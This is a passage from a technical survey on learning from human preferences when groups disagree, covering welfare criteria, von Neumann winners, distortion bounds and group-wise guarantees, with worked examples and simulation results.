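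The worst-case target resembles max-min welfare, but the reduction in data comes from learning a single predictor for all groups. Groups with conflicting preferences need one reward each, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, and adaptive sampling doesn't reduce the number of unknowns in those rewards. Shared low-rank structure does reduce it, and the data needed is again one amount shared across groups plus a small amount for each group. Combining this structure with adaptive sampling would be natural, but these theorems don't cover it.

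### Choosing whom to ask

Research on collecting preference data adaptively has mostly studied how to choose questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a nearly optimal bound on the number of labels needed when the learner picks which pairs to compare, provided that reward gaps are bounded. A developer could use such a method to choose comparisons within each group, but it doesn't determine how to divide the labeling budget among groups.

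The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the choice of annotators as part of the same design problem and notes that many selection methods assume a person's expertise is the same in every context. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) drops that assumption and selects conversations and annotators together by D-optimal design, which chooses the data that maximize the determinant of the information matrix and so minimize the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.

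That criterion favours the annotators who are most informative about the reward. This is sensible if annotators share one reward and differ mainly in reliability. But when groups want different things, a precise answer from one group cannot replace an answer from another. A criterion based on total information can then leave a group that is hard to learn about with few questions.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with comparisons that an AI model has labelled by predicting each person's choice from a profile, and uses a limited budget to replace some of those predictions with real labels. A person's "supervision utility" is 1 minus the average squared error of their labels, with real labels counted as error-free. The method, WAPA, repeatedly selects the real label that most increases a welfare function of these utilities.

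The gain from a label is roughly the expected reduction in the person's average error, multiplied by the person's weight and, in the experiments, by (U + 0.5)^(ρ−1), where U is the person's current utility. A lower ρ gives more priority to people whose preferences the labels represent badly. At ρ = −5, someone with a utility of 0.6 counts about 4.3 times as much as someone with 0.9.

Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing the unweighted average can leave one group with arbitrarily low utility, even when the budget could have met every group's minimum requirement. They also prove that buying labels one at a time in this way maximizes the estimated welfare exactly. This works because each person's utility depends only on their own labels, with diminishing returns from each further label.

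The guarantee covers only estimated welfare. WAPA estimates the first model's errors from the average prediction of several other models, so it can miss a mistake that they all share. Suppose all the models predict a 90% chance that someone prefers a response, and the true chance is 10%. WAPA then estimates the expected squared error at 0.09 when it is actually 0.73, and gives little priority to asking that person. It is therefore most likely to pass over people whose preferences AI models mispredict in the same way.

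In the training experiments, using true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in average predictive utility between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. These figures are for ρ = −5, with double weight given to a randomly chosen tenth of the people. The "true" preferences were synthetic.

### A simulation with unequal samples

Zhong and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial problem with unequal samples. The problem has three equally likely prompts (states), nine possible responses (actions) and 24 groups in three clusters of eight. There are 24 features, but the rewards depend on only three of them, one per cluster. The strength of each group's preferences is within 5% of its cluster's average. Without these small differences and a constant of 8.5 that keeps all values positive, the rewards are as follows.

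| Response | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, prompt 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| a1, prompts 2 and 3 | 3.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a2 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| a3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| a4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| a5 to a8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every group compares each of the first eight responses with a9 on each prompt. In each cluster, four groups supply n comparisons and four supply 2n, which makes 36n in total. The smaller sample size n runs from 150 to 3,000 in steps of 150, with 100 repetitions at each value.

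Zhong and colleagues compared four methods, each of which chooses among all 729 deterministic policies:

- The joint method fits the shared low-rank model and maximizes pessimistic Nash welfare.
- The independent method fits 24 weights for each group separately, without pessimism.
- Pooling by observation fits one reward and gives every comparison equal weight.
- Pooling by group also fits one reward, but gives every group equal total weight.

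The joint method had the lowest Nash suboptimality at every sample size. The independent method improved with more data but remained worse than the joint method, and both pooled methods levelled off at a substantial loss.

The rewards in the table explain the plateau. The best Nash policy chooses a1 on the first prompt, a2 on one of the others and a3 on the last, which gives group values of about 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58 above the constant. With unlimited data, a pooled reward is highest for a4 on every prompt, which gives values of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. On the first prompt, a1 beats a9 99% of the time in cluster 1 but only 68% and 56% of the time in the other two, or 74% on average. No cluster likes a4 that strongly, but it beats a9 84% of the time on average. The resulting loss in Nash welfare is about 0.056, which is small next to a total of 9.2, but the constant accounts for 8.5 of that total.

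Giving every group equal weight when pooling does not repair this loss, so the loss comes from discarding the labels, not from some groups supplying twice as much data. The design makes this result almost inevitable, however, because each cluster supplies 12n comparisons, so the unequal group counts hardly favour any cluster. If cluster 1 had supplied more than about 61% of the data, with the rest split evenly, pooling by observation would have switched to a1 on every prompt, while pooling by group would have stayed with a4. The simulation therefore shows that discarding the labels causes a loss, but it provides little evidence about the harm when one type of group dominates the data.

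Zhong and colleagues also scored the same policies by utilitarian and max-min welfare. The joint method's suboptimality was again lower than that of pooling by observation. With unlimited data, the ratio would approach roughly one half, rather than zero, under both measures because the policy is still optimized for Nash welfare.

The joint method's advantage over the independent one could come from its shared fit or its pessimism, since the independent method has neither. The errors in the estimated rewards help separate these explanations. The root-mean-square error across groups was 0.399 for the joint fit and 0.622 for the independent fit at n = 150, and 0.119 and 0.225 at n = 3,000. If errors fall as 1/√n, the independent fit would need about 3.6 times as much data to match the joint fit at the largest sample size, close to the ratio of 4.3 suggested by counting unknowns. These errors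 are averages, so they don't show that every group gained.

The width of every confidence set depends on the size of the smallest group's data set, min n_m, so the groups with 2n comparisons get sets about 1.4 times as wide as their own data would require. The radius also includes an unspecified constant, and the paper gives its main choice as 2.6 in one place and 2.4 in another. At 2.4, all 24 sets contained their true parameters in 99.15% of runs on average, well above the 95% target. Zhong and colleagues could check this because they had generated the true parameters themselves, but a developer with real comparisons would have to choose the constant without that check.

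## Preferences that no reward function can represent

The Bradley–Terry model requires every group to rank the responses consistently, and people don't always. Suppose *a* is a short answer, *b* is a little longer and more thorough, and *c* is longer and more thorough still. A group that overlooks small differences in thoroughness may choose *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* for brevity. But it may choose *c* over *a*, because the difference in thoroughness between those two is too large to overlook. A reward that explained all three choices would need R(a) > R(b) > R(c) > R(a), which is impossible. A group of many people can produce the same kind of cycle even if each member has a consistent ranking.

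A group value is an expected reward, so a group with cyclic preferences has no group value. Utilitarian, Nash and max-min welfare are then undefined, and so is leximin. A learner can still fit a reward to the data, but the result depends partly on how often the group compared each pair. If the group always follows the cycle above and compares all three pairs equally often, maximum likelihood gives the three answers equal rewards. If it compares *c* with *a* a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted reward for *a* is about 4.4 higher than for *c*. The model then predicts that the group will choose *a* over *c* 99% of the time, although the group always chooses *c*.

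### The preference matrix and the von Neumann winner

Zhong and colleagues avoid rewards by working directly with the choice probabilities. For each group m and prompt s, they define a preference matrix with entries

N_{s,m}(a, b) = 2 × P_m(a chosen over b on prompt s) − 1.

Each entry is the margin by which a group chooses *a* over *b*. It is 0.5 if the group chooses *a* 75% of the time, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if the group always chooses *b*. Swapping the two options changes the sign. Nothing else links the entries, so the matrix can represent a cycle of preferences as well as a ranking. The matrix for all groups, N_s, is the unweighted average of the M group matrices.

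In a cycle every option loses to some other option, but a lottery over the options can avoid losing on average. If one response comes from lottery p and the other from lottery q, the expected margin is pᵀN_s q. The von Neumann winner, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery, is the lottery p that maximizes this margin against the worst-case q. Choosing p and q is a symmetric zero-sum game between two players, so its value is zero and the von Neumann winner has an expected margin of at least zero against every lottery. If a single option beats every other option, the von Neumann winner always picks that option.

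Suppose *a* beats *b* 80% of the time, *b* beats *c* 70% of the time, and *c* beats *a* 60% of the time.

| Margin of | against *a* | against *b* | against *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| *b* | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| *c* | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The lottery must break even against each option. Breaking even against *a* requires 0.6 p_b = 0.2 p_c, and breaking even against *b* requires 0.6 p_a = 0.4 p_c. The solution is 1/3 for *a*, 1/6 for *b* and 1/2 for *c*. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option *c* gets the highest probability, even though it wins only narrowly, because it is the only option that beats *a*. If all three margins were equal, each option would get 1/3.

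### A pessimistic lottery

The learner doesn't know the true margins, so the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues estimates them and then allows for error. For each group, prompt and pair, it subtracts losses from wins and divides by the number of comparisons, or enters zero if the group never compared the pair. It averages these matrices with equal weight, so a group with 9,000 comparisons counts no more than a group with 100. From each entry it then subtracts the bonus

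B_s(a, b) = √(2 log(4MSA²/δ) / min_m n_m(s, a, b)),

where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of options and n_m(s, a, b) is the number of times group m compared *a* with *b* on prompt s, counted as 1 if it is zero. Finally, it solves the zero-sum game for N_s − B_s at each prompt, which linear programming can do efficiently.

The bonus depends on whichever group compared the pair least. If one group never compared it, the bonus exceeds 1, the largest possible margin, and the other groups' data on that pair are of little use. The bonus also does not account for how independent errors partly cancel in an average. If 100 groups compared a pair equally often, the standard error of the average margin is about a tenth of a typical single group's, but the bonus is as large as one group's data would require.

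### The error bound and its coverage condition

Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lottery beats the learned one at any prompt by an average margin of more than

ε = 8A log(4MSA²/δ) √(C*/n).

The same limit holds for the whole policy, averaged over prompts. Here C* is the largest value of

d_s(a, b) / (ρ(s) g_s(a, b))

over all prompts, all pairs of different options and all opposing lotteries. The numerator is the chance that the pair comes up when the von Neumann winner plays the opposing lottery. In the denominator, ρ(s) is the probability of the prompt and g_s(a, b) is the chance that a comparison on that prompt involves this pair. The March 2024 definition leaves out ρ(s), but the proof in the revision uses it, since a rare prompt yields few comparisons.

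With a reward function, the data only had to cover the best policy, but without one they must also cover everything that might beat it. If *a* is the von Neumann winner and nobody has compared *a* with *c*, the data can't rule out that *c* beats *a*. C* is then infinite, because the opposing lottery can always put probability on *c*.

The proof first shows that, with high probability, every estimated margin is within its bonus of the true margin. A second concentration inequality shows that no pair has far fewer comparisons than expected. Each step contributes a factor of √log(MSA²/δ), so the logarithm in ε is outside the square root.

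The rest of the proof follows the earlier argument for pessimism. The reduced matrix lies below the true one, so the learned lottery does at least as well in the true game as in the reduced game. In the reduced game, its worst-case margin is at least that of the true von Neumann winner. The true winner's margin is never below zero in the true game, and moving to the reduced game lowers it by at most twice the average bonus over the pairs drawn from the winner and its opponent. That opponent could be any lottery, so the proof requires data that cover the winner's comparisons with every lottery.

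### Options that every group likes less

A shared policy should at least avoid a response if every group prefers the same alternative. Theorem 4.3 limits how often the learned lottery picks such a response. Suppose every group chooses *a* over *b* at least half the time, and at least one does so more than half the time. Then the learned probability of *b* is at most

√(ε / N_s(a, b)),

where ε is the error from Theorem 4.1.

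To prove this, Zhong and colleagues transfer all of *b*'s probability to *a*. They show that the new lottery beats the old one by at least N_s(a, b) times the square of the probability transferred. By Theorem 4.1, no lottery can beat the old one by more than ε, so *b*'s probability can't be large.

With ε = 0.01, the limit is 14% if the groups choose *a* over *b* 75% of the time on average. If they choose *a* 51% of the time, the limit is 71%, and closer to a tie it exceeds 100% and excludes nothing. The theorem as stated absorbs this dependence into a constant K, which grows without bound as the options approach a tie. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, since ε shrinks like 1/√n.

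The argument requires that any group that chooses *a* over *b* at least half the time also chooses *a* over any third option at least as often as it chooses *b* over that option. This is a strong form of transitivity, and Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy it. The averaged matrix may still be cyclic, so the theorem covers cycles that arise only from disagreement between groups.

Zhong and colleagues use a simple cycle to show why they need transitivity. In their example, every group always chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. The von Neumann winner gives each option a probability of 1/3, so it sometimes picks *b* even though everyone prefers *a*. No algorithm could avoid this problem, because every group likes each of the three options less than one of the others.

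### How this departs from welfare

Zhong and colleagues describe their averaged matrix as grounded in utilitarian welfare. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the matrix and utilitarian welfare favor the same option if there are one or two groups. With one group, the option with the highest reward wins more than half its comparisons against any other. With two groups, let x and y be each group's reward for one option minus its reward for another. The first option's average win rate is above 50% exactly when x + y is positive, because the logistic curve is symmetric about zero.

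With three groups, this no longer holds. Suppose the first option's reward minus the second's is 5, −2 and −2 for the three groups. The first option is better on average by 1/3, so it is the utilitarian choice. The groups choose it 99%, 12% and 12% of the time, or 41% on average, so the von Neumann winner always picks the second option.

The logistic curve flattens for large differences, so strong preferences affect the win rate little more than moderate ones. If the first group's difference were 50 instead of 5, the utilitarian loss would rise from 1/3 to more than 15, but the average win rate would stay at 41%. Research on distortion examines how large such losses can get in the worst case. When differences are small, the curve is nearly straight and the two criteria usually agree. Dividing all three differences by ten gives the first option an average win rate of 50.8%, which also makes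 it the von Neumann winner.

The better choice depends on whether a difference of 5 for one group really outweighs a difference of 2 for each of two others. The utilitarian rule compares the sizes of these differences directly across groups, while the von Neumann winner limits how much any one group can contribute to a margin.

Averaging the matrices also hides compromises. In the earlier example where two halves of the population rank A, B and C in opposite orders, every averaged margin is zero, so every lottery is a von Neumann winner, including the one that always picks A. Yet Nash and max-min welfare are both higher for B than for A. The labels contained the information needed to find B, but averaging removed it.

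### A simulation with two groups

In their second simulation, Zhong and colleagues use one prompt, three options and two groups. The first group values the options at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the second at 0.2, 1 and 0. The learner sees only the choices, which follow the Bradley–Terry model. The first group supplies n comparisons and the second 2n, spread evenly over the three pairs. The sample size n runs from 400 to 4,000, with 500 repetitions at each value.

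When the groups are weighted equally, the first option beats the second by a margin of 0.021 (51% to 49%) and the third by 0.28, so it is the von Neumann winner. The alternative method pools the counts, which gives the second group twice the weight. The first option then wins only 44% of comparisons against the second, and the method settles on the second option, so its loss stays at 0.021. Zhong and colleagues report that the loss of their own method declines towards zero.

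That decline must be slow because, under the published settings, the bonus is well above the 0.021 margin between the top two options. The bonus is about 0.33 at n = 400 and 0.10 at n = 4,000, so the pessimistic learner splits probability between the two. Solving the game gives the second option an average probability of about 47% at the smallest sample size and 40% at the largest, so the expected loss falls only from about 0.010 to 0.008. The first option would not reliably get all the probability until n was around 100,000. Using the equally weighted matrix without a bonus would reduce the loss at n = 4,000 to about 0.002.

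The improvement over pooling therefore comes from equal weighting, and pessimism makes the result worse in this well-covered problem. Pooling would have worked as well as averaging the matrices if each group had been given equal total weight. In the first simulation, equal weights did not fix the loss. This example also contains no cycle, so it doesn't test the case that motivates the method.

A separate check confirms that the bonus is wider than the 95% coverage target requires. The full bonus covered the true margins in every repetition, and half the bonus did so in at least 99.4% of them. Coverage fell below the target only when the bonus was cut to 30% of its size or less. The theorem's guarantee is even looser. With C* = 3, as in this design, ε is about 4.8 at n = 4,000, although no margin can exceed 1, and ε drops below 1 only when n passes about 91,000.

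### Larger sets of prompts and responses

Theorem 4.1 treats every prompt and pair separately, which isn't feasible for a language model because it has too many possible responses. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) instead assumes that the margins belong to a known class G of candidate functions, so comparisons of some responses carry information about others. The paper studies a single population and adds a KL penalty with weight 1/η. Its learner fits the margins by least squares and solves the resulting game without pessimism.

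They measure error by the duality gap, the total amount that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. With high probability it is at most a constant times

(η + η³) × C_uni × log(|G|/δ) / n.

The numbers of prompts and responses don't appear directly. An earlier pessimistic method for the same kind of game had an error of order 1/√n.

The KL penalty makes each player's best reply change smoothly with the margins, as in the faster-rate results for a single reward. The game is also zero-sum, so any error in the fitted margins raises one player's payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. In the proof, the errors therefore cancel on pairs where both players depart from the equilibrium, leaving only the errors on pairs where one player keeps to the equilibrium policy. The data therefore needn't cover the learned policy separately.

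The comparisons must still cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. This condition is called unilateral coverage, and C_uni measures it. The requirement is much the same as in Theorem 4.1, and a better algorithm can't remove it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which studies games with several agents, cites results showing that covering only the equilibrium policies gives no guarantee. A function class can make the condition easier to satisfy, because C_uni depends on how far two candidate functions can differ on a pair when they nearly agree on the data. A pair that nobody compared may therefore still count as covered.

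The 1/n rate applies to the penalized game. A developer who wants the von Neumann winner itself must let η grow, which shrinks the penalty's error, of order 1/η, but increases the η³ term. Balancing the two gives a rate of n^(−1/4), slower than the n^(−1/2) rate in Theorem 4.1.

The result seems to extend easily to several groups if the aim is the equally weighted average matrix. If each comparison comes from a group chosen uniformly at random, the expected outcome for a pair is exactly its average margin, so the single-population theorem applies. If some groups supply more comparisons than others, the learner would have to reweight the data.

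Solving the game exactly is also impractical at this scale. Zhang and colleagues show that T rounds of self-play, in which each player repeatedly adjusts to the other, add an error of order η/√T. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a stabilized form of self-play converges for parametrized policies and applies it to language models. That result concerns optimization, not how many comparisons a fixed dataset needs.

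*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and approximates the equilibrium from responses sampled from the reference policy. Its "universal coverage" is the largest average ratio, over all policies, of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. This equals one over the reference policy's probability of its rarest response. If a response has 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, the value is at least about 10^30. According to the paper, no algorithm can approximate the equilibrium well when coverage is poor, meaning this value is large, or when the estimated preferences are inaccurate.

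A learner that can request new comparisons has another way to deal with missing data. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible preference models and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed win rate under the most favourable of them. The algorithm then collects comparisons of that policy's responses and removes the models that no longer fit. This optimism directs new comparisons towards policies that might be good, whereas an offline learner has to be cautious about them.

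## Disagreement inside groups and overlapping groups

The reward-based bounds model a group of thousands of clinicians as one clinician who answered thousands of questions. This works if all the clinicians want the same thing. If they disagree, the natural group value is the average over members, and the learner may not be able to recover that average from any number of comparisons.

### Why more comparisons may not help

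Suppose each member of a group attaches a utility between 0 and 1 to every response, and chooses *a* over *b* with probability

σ(β(u(a) − u(b))).

Members have different utilities but share the same β, which measures how reliably their choices follow utility. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. The reward used so far is utility multiplied by β.

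Take β = 5 and a group with two kinds of members, each of whom compares A with B once.

| Members | Share of group | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 32% | 1 | 0 |
| Others | 68% | 0 | 0.2 |

The enthusiasts choose A 99.3% of the time and the others 27% of the time, so the group as a whole chooses A 50% of the time. The average utility is 0.32 for A and 0.14 for B, so A is better. If we exchange A and B in the table, B becomes the better response, but the group still chooses A 50% of the time. A group whose members are all indifferent would produce the same rate. Since each person makes only one comparison, the data contain only this rate, and comparisons from more people would only measure it more precisely.

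Maximum likelihood gives A and B equal rewards here, although A's reward is actually about 0.9 higher. The confidence set shrinks around a difference of zero, so pessimism eventually fails, as it did when a group's reward lay outside the shared subspace.

Several comparisons from the same person can help. Suppose there is a third response, C, and the enthusiasts value one favourite at 1 and the other two responses at 0, while everyone else values the favourite at 0 and the others at 0.2. Every pair is still evenly split. But if each member compares A with both B and C, A wins both comparisons 36% of the time when it is the favourite and 25% of the time when it isn't, provided that a member's two choices are independent given their utilities. A learner can therefore find the favourite if the data record which comparisons came from the same person.

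### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare can be lost because of this missing information. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

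Their lower bound uses the same kind of population with many responses, one of which is the enthusiasts' favourite. Every comparison is a fair coin toss, so the learner can only guess which response is the favourite, and with enough responses it nearly always guesses wrong. With the utilities in the table, the best response is then about 2.3 times as good as the one chosen. Weakening the majority's preferences further, and adjusting the shares to keep every pair evenly split, pushes the ratio up towards

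(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

This factor is about 1.08 at β = 1, 1.31 at β = 2, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse because the noise reveals how strong preferences are. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time. This corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a factor of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

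The von Neumann winner, the lottery that no other lottery beats on average, attains this factor exactly. The proof replaces the curved relation between utilities and margins with a linear one. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2β(Lu − ℓv).

The left-hand side is the margin by which a person chooses the response worth u over the one worth v. If u is larger, the margin is at most 2βL(u − v), because the curve lies below its tangent at zero. Since ℓ is no larger than L, this bound is at most the right-hand side. If v is larger, the margin is negative and at most −2βℓ(v − u), because the curve lies above the straight line joining its values at 0 and β. Replacing ℓu with Lu turns this bound into the right-hand side and can only increase it.

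Averaging over people turns u and v into average utilities. W is the average utility of the von Neumann winner, and W* is that of the best lottery. The winner's margin against the best lottery is at least zero, so LW − ℓW* ≥ 0, and therefore W*/W ≤ L/ℓ, which is the factor in the lower bound.

No method can do better in the worst case if each person makes one comparison. If each person makes two or more, the same lower bound applies to every method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses to all the others, where m is the number of responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a more elaborate method could beat this bound by using the correlations between a person's choices.

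### What happens with a single fitted reward

The distortion of standard RLHF is at most the square of the optimal factor, or about 6.4 at β = 5, when there is no limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy. In that case, it grows at least as fast as β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with β when the KL divergence is limited.

Suppose that β = 10 and almost everyone values responses *a*, *b* and *c* at 0.1, 0 and 1, while 2 people in 10,000 value *b* at 1 and both *a* and *c* at 0. If *c* appears in comparisons at least 100,000 times as often as *a* or *b*, the fitted rewards of *a* and *b* depend almost entirely on how often each beats *c*. The majority nearly always chooses *c*, so the minority's choices are enough to make *b* beat *c* more often than *a* does (0.025% of the time compared with 0.022%). The fitted reward ranks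 *b* above *a*, although the average utility of *a* is about 500 times as high. This ranking does no harm if the policy can give *c*. But if the KL limit keeps the policy close to a reference policy that almost never gives *c*, the policy has to choose between *a* and *b*, and it chooses *b*.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth to this mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. In a representative regime, RLHF with clipping, which limits the size of the fitted rewards, has distortion of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible order. A single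 fitted reward is therefore a reasonable way to pursue average utility, as long as developers collect comparisons of responses the model tends to give.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A policy can have high average utility over the whole population and still give one group zero utility. Suppose 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The von Neumann winner always picks A, which gives the highest average utility possible with a single lottery but gives the 40% zero utility.

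*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal factor to every group in a list that the developer fixes in advance. The groups may overlap, so one person can belong to the groups for clinicians, people under 40 and women. The algorithm has access to each user's memberships during and after training, and may serve users with different memberships differently.

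This makes the problem different from choosing one policy for everyone. A policy that takes the memberships as input can give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, so nobody has to compromise. The result helps a developer who can adapt a model to its users, but it doesn't help someone write a public notice that everybody reads.

If the groups did not overlap, the learner could find a separate von Neumann winner for each one. When groups overlap, a user can belong to several of them but can receive only one lottery. Treating each combination of memberships as its own group would mean solving up to 2^K problems for K groups, which is over a million for K = 20, and most combinations would have few or no users.

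Brodkey and colleagues instead ask for a policy that no fixed lottery beats by much within any group. A policy's exploitability for group k is the largest average margin by which any fixed lottery beats it among the group's members. When exploitability is zero, no fixed lottery beats the policy on average within the group, just as none beats the von Neumann winner on average in a whole population.

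### How GLHF works

Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), handles one prompt with m possible responses. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group and learns from a single comparison per user. With active sampling, in which the current policy influences which responses the user compares, it works as follows:

1. Every group starts with a weight of 1/K and a copy of the reference lottery.
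2. When a user arrives, the algorithm averages the lotteries of that user's groups. Each group's influence on the average is proportional to its weight times its learning rate.
3. The algorithm draws one response from this average and another at random from the remaining responses, and the user chooses between them.
4. The comparison produces a score for each response. If the average lottery gives probability p to the winner and q to the loser, the winner scores q/(p + q), the loser scores −p/(p + q), and all other responses score zero.
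5. For each of the user's groups, the algorithm computes the average score r of the group's own lottery and multiplies the group's weight by 1 + αr, where α is a learning rate. It also multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × score), with another learning rate η, and rescales the result. If the new lottery exceeds the KL limit, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted one.
6. After T users, the final policy gives a new user the average of the T lotteries that the algorithm would have served to someone with the same memberships.

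A surprising win changes the lotteries more than an expected one. If the winner had probability 0.2 and the loser 0.6, the winner scores 0.75, but with the probabilities reversed it scores 0.25. The learning rates fall as a group accumulates scores, and each time they fall, the algorithm pulls the group's weight and lottery slightly back towards their starting values.

The scores in step 4 are chosen so that the lottery served to the user has an average score of zero. The changes to the weights in step 5 therefore cancel out, so one group's weight can grow only if others shrink. The adjustments for falling learning rates can increase the total weight, but never above 1 + ½ log(T + 1). A group's lottery therefore cannot outscore the served policy for long, because the group's weight would exceed this limit. The exponential update ensures that no fixed lottery outscores the group's own lottery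 by much. Adding the two bounds limits how far any fixed lottery can outscore the served policy among the group's members.

The remaining step is to generalize from the observed scores to the population. The algorithm fixes its policy for every combination of memberships before each user arrives, so each comparison tests that policy on new data, and the sampling errors largely cancel over many users.

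### How many users Theorem 4 requires

Write p_k for group k's share of the population and τ for the KL limit. Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's exploitability is at most

8√(RH/(Tp_k)) + 8RH/(Tp_k).

Here R is m − 1 with active sampling. If the algorithm draws pairs uniformly at random instead, R is m(m − 1)/2. The other quantity is

H = τ + max{1, log[K(1 + ½ log(T + 1))]} + log(2K/δ).

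The theorem requires no utilities and no Bradley–Terry model, only users who come independently from the population.

With four responses, five groups, δ = 0.05, active sampling and no binding KL limit, a uniform reference lottery gives τ = log 4, or about 1.39. H is then about 10 and R is 3.

| Users | Group with 50% share | Group with 10% share | Group with 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
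| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

No margin can exceed 1, so the bound for the 10% group is vacuous at 10,000 users and drops below 1 only above about 24,000 users. At a million users, it guarantees that no fixed lottery beats the policy among the group's members by a margin of more than about 0.14 (57% to 43%).

A group's share matters because Tp_k is the expected number of its members among the users. A group with a tenth of another's share needs ten times as many users in total for the same bound. Unlike under the smallest-sample rule of Zhong and colleagues, a small group doesn't loosen the bound for a large one. The number of groups has much less effect on the bound because it enters through logarithms. At a million users, going from 5 groups to 500 less than doubles H.

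The number of responses is a more serious limit. Active sampling makes R grow in proportion to m instead of m², which cuts the data the bound requires by a factor of 50 for 100 responses. Even then, the theorem doesn't extend to every answer a language model could give, and it covers only one prompt at a time.

### From margins to welfare

The linear inequality converts a margin within a group into average utility, just as it does for a whole population. If group k's exploitability is at most ε and its members follow the Bradley–Terry model with a common β, then

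W_k(π) ≥ (ℓ/L)W_k* − ε/(2βL).

W_k(π) is the group's average utility under the policy, and W_k* is its average utility under the best fixed lottery for that group. With unlimited data, every group's distortion is at most the optimal factor. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor when group memberships carry no information about preferences.

Suppose β = 5, there are a million users, and the best lottery would give the 10% group an average utility of 0.8. The guarantee is then about 0.26. Nearly all the shortfall comes from the distortion factor, and sampling error accounts for only 0.06. At β = 1 the guarantee rises to 0.45, but the loss from sampling error also rises, to 0.29, because noisier choices make a given margin correspond to a larger difference in utility.

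These numbers allow for the worst possible disagreement inside a group. Theorem 7 gives a better guarantee for groups whose members mostly agree. It uses the residual Res_k, the average utility that members would get if each received their own favourite response, minus W_k*. The guarantee is

W_k(π) ≥ W_k* − ε/(2βℓ) − (L/ℓ − 1)Res_k.

The proof applies the same inequality to each person's shortfall from their own favourite instead of to their utility. Suppose β = 5, members would get an average utility of 0.90 if each received their own favourite, and the best single lottery gives them an average of 0.88. With unlimited data, Theorem 7 guarantees about 0.85, while the general bound guarantees only 0.35. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to always choose it, the residual is zero and the distortion approaches 1.

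A tight KL limit can make the residual large even when members agree, because it stops the policy from giving their favourite often enough. For a divided group, Theorem 7 can be weaker than the general bound. In the example with A and B, Theorem 7 guarantees 0.11 and the general bound guarantees 0.13.

Developers can't always tell from the comparisons whether a group is indifferent or divided. An indifferent group has a residual of zero, and the divided group in the example has a residual of 0.14, yet both choose A exactly half the time. The theorem therefore supports defining groups by characteristics that plausibly correlate with shared preferences, but single comparisons may not confirm that the members agree.

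A guarantee for each group doesn't necessarily cover the whole population either. For example, suppose a population has three equally common types of user, who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives A only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in both groups but 3 in the population, because type 2 counts in both group averages. Brodkey and colleagues point out that adding a group containing everybody restores the population guarantee. The guarantee also carries over if the groups cover the population without overlapping.

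### The coffee experiment

To test GLHF, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,744 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They rescaled the ratings from 1–5 to 0–1, treated them as utilities, and set aside data from 375 people for choosing the groups. The six groups were everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Each person in the training data made one simulated comparison, always choosing the higher-rated coffee and breaking ties at random. They used the other ratings to measure average utility.

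| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Von Neumann winner for everybody | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

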